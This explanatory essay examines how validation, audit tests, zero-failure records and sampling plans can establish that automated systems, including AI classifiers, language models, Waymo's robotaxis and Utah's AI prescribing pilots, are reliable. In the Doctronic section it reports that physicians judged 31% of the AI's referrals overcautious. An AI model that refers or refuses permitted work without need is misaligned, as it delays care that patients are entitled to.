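The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, and this figure falls within level 2, which covers rates from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 100.

The software that closes the valve has no comparable rate. It doesn't wear out, so an error in its logic has been there since the first day and causes a failure whenever the trigger condition arises. How often that happens depends on the plant. The trigger might be a pressure drop during a restart, which happens every week at one plant and never at another. A failure rate measured at the second plant would not predict failures at the first. The annual test would not reveal the error unless it included a restart.

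IEC 61508 therefore requires a disciplined development process for software instead of a numerical estimate of its reliability. Engineers write down what the software must do, design it in separate modules, review and test each one, and check the finished system against the original requirements. The standard recommends more demanding techniques at higher safety integrity levels, up to mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Before anyone modifies the software, engineers must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks. Under strict conditions, they can also use a long operating history as evidence that the software is safe.

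These methods find and prevent faults, but the standard doesn't establish what failure rate a given set of techniques achieves. Two teams could follow the same recommendations and leave different numbers of errors behind. Safety engineers accept this because putting a precise figure on an error that nobody has found yet would be worse.

### The audit test of one

Auditors who want to rely on a company's controls have to test whether those controls work. If a clerk compares each invoice with the purchase order before paying it, the auditor typically checks 25 or more examples, since the clerk might be careless on some days. Even 25 examples without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 11%. If a program makes the comparison and blocks any payment that doesn't match, the auditor may need just one test.

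ISA 330, the international auditing standard on responding to risks, explains that computers process transactions consistently, so an automated control should keep working the same way unless someone changes the program or the tables and files it uses. Once auditors have shown that the control works, they can test the company's general controls over its computer systems, such as the rules on who may alter a program and who approves the change.

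The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, applies the same argument across years in its standard AS 2201. Auditors establish a baseline by testing the automated control thoroughly. In later years they can skip that test if the controls over program changes, access and computer operations are still effective and they have verified that the automated control itself has not changed. A system report of the program's last compilation date can help verify this. The PCAOB expects auditors to renew the baseline after a time. ISA 330 requires a new test at least every third audit, or every year if the control addresses a significant risk.

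In practice, "one test" means one test of each path through the program. An auditor who submits a matching invoice learns that the program pays it, but has to submit a mismatched one to learn whether the program blocks it. If the program handles foreign-currency invoices separately, those need a test too. The method works because someone can read the program's rules and list the paths.

### What allows a proof to carry over

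In all three fields, people draw conclusions about outputs that nobody will check. Five conditions make this reasonable.

| Condition | Steam steriliser | Automated invoice check |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | The same heat kills the same share of microbes | The program applies the same rule every time |
| The version is fixed | Equipment, cycle and loading pattern stay as validated | Program and tables are those the auditor tested |
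| Inputs stay within a known range | Each batch has limits on the number and toughness of microbes | Every invoice has the fields that the rule reads |
| A specification defines what is correct | At most one unit in a million is non-sterile | Payment requires a matching order and receipt |
| Change control applies | Staff revalidate after any change to a critical setting | Nobody can alter the program without approval |

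Change control is the rule that nobody may alter a validated process without a new assessment. It keeps the other conditions true after validation ends.

A process can meet the other four conditions and still be wrong every time if its specification is wrong. Validating Washington State's release-date program against the department's mistaken formula could only confirm that the program followed that formula.

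### Does a frozen classifier qualify?

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, a supplement to the EU's manufacturing rules, is the most detailed attempt to apply such conditions to AI. It went out for consultation in July 2025. For work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it permits only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. A typical example is an image classifier that accepts or rejects tablets.

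Such a model meets the first condition, but this proves less than it does for an ordinary program. No two photographs of tablets are identical, so the auditor's test of one applies to another only if there is some reason to think that the model treats similar photographs alike. Although a programmer can see from the code which invoices will follow the same path, nobody can tell from a neural network's millions of parameters which photographs it will treat alike. Its owner therefore has to test it statistically, on many examples of every kind it will encounter.

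Annex 22 requires manufacturers to validate the process itself. They must describe the expected inputs in detail, including rare variations, and divide them into subgroups by characteristics such as factory, material or type of defect. Each subgroup needs enough test cases for a statistically sound result. Ruling out a 1% error rate in each of 20 subgroups takes 20 × 299, or 5,980, error-free cases, and someone must establish the correct answer for every one. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so manufacturers need to measure how well their human inspectors perform, a figure many companies probably don't have.

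Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a failure that occurred when inputs left the validated range. A drug company used an AI tool to rate how serious its manufacturing incidents were, and quality staff approved each rating. The tool always rated one site's incidents low or medium, though some should have been rated high. It had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When a report lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the tool defaulted to a modest risk rating. Each rating looked plausible by itself, and consultants found the pattern only by comparing several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before any new site can use the tool.

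The draft rules would have required this assessment from the start. They also tell manufacturers to monitor whether inputs are drifting away from those in the tests. They suggest that a model could mark a case as "undecided" if its confidence is very low, which would catch some unfamiliar inputs but not confident mistakes.

With these precautions, a frozen classifier can come fairly close to a proven process for a narrow task such as inspecting tablets under fixed lighting. But the evidence is still a measured error rate for known subgroups. There is no theory, as there is for the steriliser, to justify extrapolating to rates far below those observed, and any subgroup that nobody thought of remains untested.

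### Does a language model updated by its vendor qualify?

#### Random variation

A language model can be validated even though its answers can vary from run to run, but a single test is not enough. Sterilisation is also random, in that nobody can say which microbe will die in a given minute, and validation in both cases depends on the probability staying constant. If a model gets 1% of a certain type of claim wrong at random, repeated tests on enough claims can establish that rate, and it will hold for later claims of the same type. On repeatability, the draft Annex 22 is stricter than the statistics require, though repeatable output does make a failure much easier to investigate.

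#### Versions and changes

Vendor updates are a more serious obstacle. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, gives the example of a camera system that inspects vials reliably for a year until a routine supplier update replaces its model. The screens look the same, but the manufacturer using the system has not validated the new model. The same can happen to a classifier, and it is more likely with a language model accessed over the internet, because the vendor controls the model and may retire the version the customer tested.

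Under the audit standard AS 2201, purchased software is especially suitable for a baseline if the customer cannot alter the code. This made sense when software stayed the same after the vendor delivered it. But the vendor of a hosted model can alter the code even though the customer can't, and controls over the customer's programmers don't prevent that.

A company can avoid this problem by downloading a model with open weights and running a fixed copy. It must also freeze everything else that shapes the answers, including the standing instructions, the documents the model looks up and the tools it can use. ISA 330 treats tables and files as part of an automated control, and a folder of reference documents plays the same role, so adding a new policy memo to the folder changes the process.

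#### Inputs and correct answers

Even a frozen language model is hard to validate if it accepts free text, because nobody can list every kind of message people might send. Narrowing the task makes validation easier. For example, a model that only copies the date and cause of death from a standard certificate has a limited range of inputs, and each answer is either right or wrong.

A summary of a veteran's medical file is a much harder case. Many summaries would be acceptable, and no short rule tells a complete one from one that leaves out something important. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, call this the "test oracle problem", and observe that for AI the correct output is often undefined or uncertain. Their remedy begins with a numerical limit agreed with the people who need the system, for example that a fraud detector must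 catch at least 95% of frauds. They then test the system on a sample divided into strata and resample the results 1,000 times to get a confidence interval. Finally, they calculate a capability index:

$$C=\frac{\text{average}-\text{limit}}{\text{average}-\text{lower end of the interval}}$$

An index below 1 is unacceptable and one above 2 is excellent. Agreeing on a limit first is sound practice, but the index is a flawed measure of capability. The interval narrows as the test grows, so the index rises even if the system stays the same. A detector that catches 95.5% of frauds would score about 0.6 when tested on 2,500 frauds, about 1.2 on 10,000, and about 2.5 on 40,000, going from unacceptable to excellent without improving. The index is useful for judging how sure one can be that the average is above the limit, but it doesn't measure how consistently the system performs from one case to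 the next.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, lists three further conflicts between language models and the draft Annex 22. The draft requires test data that the model has never seen, but users seldom know what a language model was trained on. It calls for identifying the features that led to each decision, but a language model's explanation may be made up afterwards. It also relies on confidence scores, but a language model's probabilities measure how likely the next word is, not whether a statement is true. The first conflict is the easiest to reduce, because the draft suggests collecting test data after training has ended, and a company could use its own recent records for this.

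### How the rules of 2025 and 2026 respond

#### Medicines

The draft Annex 22 says that language models and other generative AI should not be used in critical manufacturing work. In less critical work, qualified staff must make sure the outputs are suitable. As of 4 November 2026, it was still a draft and had received about 1,300 comments. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

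The ban may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), which announces an expert workshop, reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. An EMA official told Cell & Gene (2026) that the feedback favoured judging each use by its risk instead of classifying it by technology. The workshop asked experts how a manufacturer could validate a model that changes and track changes by a cloud supplier, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards.

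Much of the discussion concerned guardrails, which are filters that block or flag a model's bad outputs. Relying on them would differ from the regime in the draft, because the manufacturer would be going back to full inspection of outputs, by machine. The manufacturer would also need to show that the guardrail doesn't fail in the same cases as the model. If a fixed, well-specified guardrail can detect every unacceptable output, the manufacturer can validate the guardrail and worry less about the model. That is plausible for a dose outside a permitted range, but much less so for an investigation report that omits the real cause of a failure.

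The draft also lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, the manufacturer must train that person and monitor their performance as it would for any manual process, and may have to review every output. This is better than assuming that human oversight works. However, the quality staff who approved the packaging site's ratings were doing this kind of review, and nobody could see the error by looking at one incident at a time.

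The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a less categorical approach in its guidance on computer software assurance, which became final in September 2025. The guidance covers software used to make medical devices, not the software inside them. It asks manufacturers to consider what would happen if a piece of this software failed. If a failure could endanger patients, they need rigorous tests and equally rigorous records. For other software, they can use informal methods such as "error guessing", where experienced testers try the inputs most likely to cause failures. These methods suit systematic errors because a tester who suspects that a particular condition triggers an error can test it directly.

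For AI in a medical device, the FDA allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. This keeps change control in place while letting the model improve, but it requires the manufacturer to know in advance what will change. A hospital using a general-purpose language model can't write such a plan for updates the vendor hasn't announced.

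The FDA and EMA have jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development that are more general. *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* includes a clear context of use, performance assessment proportionate to risk, and management throughout a system's life. The principles correspond to several of the five conditions, but each company still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

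#### Functional safety

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions AI, except to advise against using it to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, offers more guidance by sorting AI technology into three classes. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify other methods that would demonstrate the necessary properties. In Class III, no known set of methods would demonstrate them. A small frozen classifier might qualify for Class II, whereas a language model that controls machinery from free-text instructions looks much more like Class III. The two organisations began work on a successor, TS 22440, to turn this analysis into requirements.

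Engineers can often avoid the question by keeping AI out of the safety function. An AI system might adjust a furnace to save fuel while a separate, conventional device cuts the power above a fixed temperature. The engineers then need to validate only the cut-off device, which is simple enough for the usual methods. This works because a single temperature separates safe from unsafe. A benefits office has no such limit that would stop every wrongful refusal, although one could catch some other errors, such as payments above the legal maximum.

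#### Audit

Audit regulators have so far concentrated on auditors' own use of AI. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits, along with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The review found that the firms checked tools before putting them into use but did not formally monitor how the tools then affected audit quality.

ISA 330 justifies testing an automated control only once on the grounds that computer processing is consistent and changes to it are controlled. Neither reason applies to a hosted language model that approves invoices, because its answers may vary and its vendor may replace it. By the standard's reasoning, an auditor should therefore test the model's approvals more like a clerk's. Even then, 25 correct approvals from before an update are poor evidence about approvals made after it. The company could instead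 have the model read the invoice and let a conventional program compare the figures with the purchase order. The auditor could test that program once, and would need a sample only to estimate how often the model misreads an invoice.

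## What a record without failures can prove

Many processes never go through formal validation, and people call them proven because they have run for a long time without failing. The strength of this evidence depends on how many independent trials it includes. As in zero-defect sampling, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

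### Accepting an inspection machine

Factories that supply the US military often use machines to inspect parts at the end of the production line, and someone has to test each machine before relying on its verdicts. In the test, the machine inspects "masters", which are parts made to be either good or defective, and it must pass the good ones and reject the rest. Roberts (2025), of the US Army's armaments research centre, describes a typical requirement of showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 80% confidence. If the machine may not fail at all, the number of trials is

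$$n=\frac{\ln(0.2)}{\ln(0.999)}\approx1{,}609$$

Each trial takes about an hour, including setup, so the test takes 40 working weeks. Raising the confidence to 95% would require 2,995 trials. Allowing one failure would require about as many, even at 80% confidence.

Roberts points out that engineers need far fewer trials if they analyse the machine's measurements instead of its verdicts. If the machine measures a good part 30 times and the readings average at least 3.5 standard deviations inside the rejection limit, the engineers can be 80% confident that fewer than one reading in 1,000 would cross that limit. This assumes that the readings follow a bell curve even in its far tail, where 30 readings provide almost no evidence.

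Systematic errors undermine both methods. Suppose testers put 20 masters through the machine about 80 times each. If the machine always gives the same result for a given master, the 1,609 trials contain only 20 independent results. Even if those masters were a random selection of the parts it will inspect, 20 results without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 7.7%, at 80% confidence. The repeats help to detect random errors, such as those from a part that slips in its holder. But if the software can't recognise a crack near the edge, and no master has one there, the testers could repeat the trials for years without discovering this.

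### Ten billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied the same arithmetic to programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Software faults are systematic, but inputs from the outside world are unpredictable, so failures still appear random. We can therefore define a failure rate for a program in a particular environment.

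Suppose the program is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, which means an average of at least ten billion hours between failures. The two NASA researchers calculated how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

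Cost rarely allows more than ten copies, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Demonstrating the rate at 95% confidence without any failures would take three times as long as a test expected to produce one failure.

Debugging doesn't solve this problem. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they remove faults, fit a curve, and extrapolate to the finished program. Butler and Finelli tried this with six experimental programs. In one, the probability of failure per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% by the sixth fault. At ten inputs a second, the curve reached the required rate only after 23 faults, and finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

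Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and process them fast. If a program gets one input a month and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, testers could run enough inputs in 16 days. A benefits program resembles this case, since a computer could run millions of test claims overnight. However, Butler and Finelli note that testers also have to check whether each answer is right. If a clerk takes 30 minutes to check each claim, even the 3,000 claims needed for a limit of one error in 1,000 would take 1,500 hours.

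### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They also defend the demanding targets, because even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

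They describe the initial belief with a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in }t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

An observer with no prior knowledge sets a to 1 and b to 0, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. The chance that a failure-free record will double in length is always 50%, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving the program even odds of surviving another billion.

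Prior knowledge helps, but at these levels it has to supply nearly all the support for the claim. With a still at 1, the program has even odds of running for b + t₀ hours without failure, where b comes from the prior and t₀ is the length of the test. Claiming a million hours after a 1,000-hour test therefore requires having believed in 999,000 hours before the test.

The developers' track record could be a basis for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced an adequate program in each of n past projects. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is about 92%, which is respectable but leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new program misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the projects were alike and that somebody could tell whether the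 earlier programs had met their targets.

### Belief that a program has no faults

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what an expert can justify when confident of a claim but not certain. If the expert is 99% sure that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and assumes the worst about the remaining 1%, that the program fails every time, the cautious estimate is about one failure in 100 uses, almost all of it due to the 1% doubt.

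*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis supervised by Littlewood and Bloomfield, studies a different kind of belief, that a program contains no faults at all. Such a belief can make a short test much more valuable. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is faultless and has no view on how often it fails otherwise. After 1,000 clean trials, the chance that the next trial fails is at most about 1 in 25,000, whatever the failure rate of a faulty version. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, it is about 1 in 1,000. The difference is greater over a million further trials, where the probability of no failures is at least 90% for the first assessor and only 0.1% for the second.

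That reasoning is sound, but it depends on justifying the 90% confidence. A mathematical proof might justify it for a short program, but Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. This is compatible with the earlier papers' concession that testing can support modest targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest integrity level, even though, by the standard's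 own account, such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### When past trials stop counting

A record is strong evidence only for the conditions it contains. Suppose a program has decided 100,000 claims without an error, and 50 of the claimants had income from abroad. The overall error rate is then below 0.003% with 95% confidence, but the rate for claimants with foreign income could be as high as 5.8%. If the agency extends the program to a border region where 5% of claimants have foreign income, the error rate could be about 0.3%, roughly 100 times the 0.003% limit. The agency can still rely on the other 99,950 decisions as evidence about domestic claims, but it has only 50 trials for foreign income.

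Changing the program also restarts part of the count of runs without failure. If programmers can show that a change affects only one rule, the record for the other rules remains valid, which is one reason for change control. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. It is much harder to show that a change to a neural network leaves the rest of its behaviour the same, so the owner may have to restart most of the count.

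A system can still contain faults after long service, even without any changes. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An owner of one copy could ignore such a fault, but with 10,000 copies in service, it would cause an error somewhere every six months. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

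A record also contains only the failures that somebody noticed. Washington State's release-date program would have looked proven for its first ten years.

### Waymo's average

Driverless cars have an unusually long record, though it includes failures. In September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June. It estimated that they had avoided 841 such crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance could plausibly account for only a few percentage points of the difference.

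Outside researchers broadly agree. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). The comparison has weaknesses, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and half of Waymo's crashes occurred on streets with limits under 25 miles an hour. But the reduction is too large for these weaknesses to easily explain.

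Waymo is fairly open about what the average covers. In its safety data through March 2026, the company compares crashes only on surface streets, because it had driven too few freeway miles. It pools all software versions and says it judges whether a new version is safe through a separate process of tests and acceptance criteria. It doesn't report fatal crashes separately, also for lack of miles. Even 270 million miles with no fatal crash would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

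### The freeway closures

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said at the time that "the edge cases are different" on freeways (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo's cars began driving into roadworks five months after the launch.

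| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix, in six incidents | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software by 29 June |
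| 5 November | Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 | California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

The first two rows come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo reported that all 3,871 of those cars had the defect. The software either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. One passenger described the car speeding up past construction signs in May while police chased it (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

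On 6 November, the day after the third set of incidents, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its ban on 11 November, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Eight days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The other followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer directing traffic until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already updated the software for that problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 closed-lane incidents in the filing, all between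 1 October and 9 November.

The cars fail together because they all run essentially the same driving software. This was even clearer in an earlier case in Phoenix, where a Waymo car misjudged and hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and minutes later a second Waymo car made the same mistake and hit the same pickup (CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024)). If people had been driving, the second driver would have been a different person and might not have made the same mistake.

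### How both can be true

According to Waymo, none of the freeway closure incidents caused a collision or injury, so they add nothing to a count of injury crashes. Even if all 13 incidents in April and May had injured someone, and Waymo had included them in its comparison, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 81%. An average over 270 million miles therefore can't reveal the danger this fault poses to a road worker in a closed lane.

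According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such edge cases. His criticism of how companies use the average is fair, but it doesn't make the average false. Waymo's estimate of avoided injury crashes rose from 707 to 841 between the end of March and the end of June 2026. People driving ordinary cars over the same miles in those three months might have had about 134 more injury crashes.

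The cars' average safety record is therefore a good reason to keep them on city streets, but their shared fault is a reason to keep them away from the conditions that trigger it. California's ban, which applies only to freeways, does roughly that. A ban on entering construction zones would be narrower, but the cars couldn't obey it because they can't recognise those zones, whereas they can easily tell whether they are on a freeway. Nobody can estimate well what the ban gives up in safety, if anything, because without a freeway comparison we can't tell whether Waymo's freeway rides were safer on average than the human driving that may replace them.

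The California DMV will lift the restrictions once Waymo shows that its corrections work, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Completing a software update does not show this. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, and reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all of them had already received the new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether that update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after the update.

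Tests for the freeway fault should count closures, because even a million miles of open road would not show how the software handles cones. Showing with 95% confidence that the repaired software fails at no more than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Those encounters would also need to vary in layout, lighting and signs, since seven cars passing the same row of cones in one night provide little more evidence than one car.

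## Starting with full inspection and reducing it

A new automated process has no track record, so someone has to check its first outputs. One way to build a track record safely is to check every output at first, then check fewer as correct outputs accumulate. Harold Dodge, who helped develop the early sampling plans, published a rule of this kind for factories in 1943. Utah now applies a looser version to AI systems that prescribe medicine.

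### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Acceptance sampling needs lots, but a conveyor belt delivers one item after another. Dodge's *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* therefore does without them. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the plan, the inspector

1. checks every item in the order of production until i items in a row are good;
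2. then checks only a fraction f of the items;
3. goes back to checking every item as soon as a sampled one is defective, and starts the count again.

Let p be the probability that an item is defective. If errors are independent, the average number of items the inspector checks before completing a run of i good ones is

$$u=\frac{1-(1-p)^i}{p(1-p)^i}$$

Once sampling starts, the inspector finds a defect once in every 1/p checks. Only a fraction f of the items get a check, so a sampling period lasts v = 1/(fp) items on average. The inspector checks all of the first group and a fraction f of the second, which gives the average fraction inspected:

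$$F=\frac{u+fv}{u+v}=\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

With f = 5%, i = 100 and a defect rate of 1%, a period of full inspection lasts 173 items on average, and a sampling period lasts 2,000, of which the inspector checks 100. Overall, the inspector checks about 13% of the items. If good items replace the defective ones found, 0.87% of the released items are still defective.

The plan therefore removes only about an eighth of the defects at that rate. It removes a much larger share when quality gets worse, because the inspector spends more time on full inspection.

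| Defect rate before inspection | Share of items inspected | Defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 8.0% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% |

The rate after inspection never exceeds about 1.5%, whatever the steady rate before it.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every defect and that inspection doesn't damage the item, a restriction that Mikami (1956) states in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*. They also assume that enough inspectors are available at short notice, since going from 5% to full inspection multiplies the work by 20. Most importantly, Dodge assumed that the process was in statistical control.

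Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that last assumption, but a higher one. In the worst case, the process makes only good items during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. With f = 5%, the first defective item sampled is on average the 20th made, and the 19 before it have already gone out. Full inspection then resumes until 100 good items have passed. So 19 in every 120 items go out defective, or 15.8%, about ten times the limit for a process in control. Software updated just after full inspection ends could behave much like this.

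Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, changed what the inspector does after finding a defect during sampling, and worked out limits for the new procedures without assuming that the process was in control. For automated decisions, the rule for resuming sampling needs changing too. Suppose an inspector catches the benefits program's error on one claim with foreign income and returns to full inspection. If such claims are 0.5% of the total, there is a 61% chance that the next 100 claims include none, and sampling then resumes with the fault still in the program. A run of correct outputs is enough to show that a burst of random errors has passed, but after a systematic error, someone should find and repair the cause before sampling resumes.

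### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time so the state can study a product under supervision. Its first prescribing pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases. The office later made a similar agreement with Legion Health for psychiatric medicines.

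In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne without the patient having to see a doctor. The system analyzes photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Pilot | Physicians check before release | Physicians check afterwards | Later checks |
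|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% each month |

Accounts differ on the frequency of review in Nolla's later stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly sample in the third. It adds that two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. The longer a sampled prescription waits for review, the more patients a new fault can affect.

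#### What the first few hundred cases can show

If the first 100 cases are all correct, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If the first 500 are, it is below about 0.6%. These limits apply only to patients like those already treated, and to the version of the system that treated them. If a new fault affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it affects none of the first 500. If the company replaces the model after the 500th patient, the 500 cases are evidence only about the old model.

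The state also does not require a clean record. Nolla can apply to leave the first stage once physicians have agreed with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it has missed no "hard stops", the rules that block or refer patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Legion's terms are stricter. It needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two renewal pilots. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass the first test 44% of the time but the second only about 0.5%.

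A perfect score on hard stops may rest on very few cases. If 2% of applicants should trigger one, 500 applicants include about ten. If the system stops all ten, that rules out only a miss rate above 26%. A few hundred invented patients with one hard stop each would test these rules more thoroughly than several thousand ordinary ones. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tried more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and the state has outside firms stress-test the guardrails.

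#### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

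Out of 100 requests, the system and the physician agreed on about 85. In about nine, the system referred a patient it could have handled, which wastes time but is otherwise harmless. The remaining six or seven are more worrying, because without prior review those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

Under Dodge's rule, Doctronic would almost never leave full inspection if every disagreement counted as a defect. At a 9% disagreement rate, the chance of 250 agreements in a row is less than one in ten billion. Counting every disagreement would be too harsh, since a physician who asks for a blood test hasn't shown that the renewal was wrong. According to slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reviewers agree with the system as often as with one another. The office has each disagreement scored for risk, and in an early update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation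 Agreement* page, it reported scores from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious safety incidents. Scoring the disagreements is sensible, but it leaves open how many moderate ones are too many. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark without setting a number.

#### The argument over reducing review

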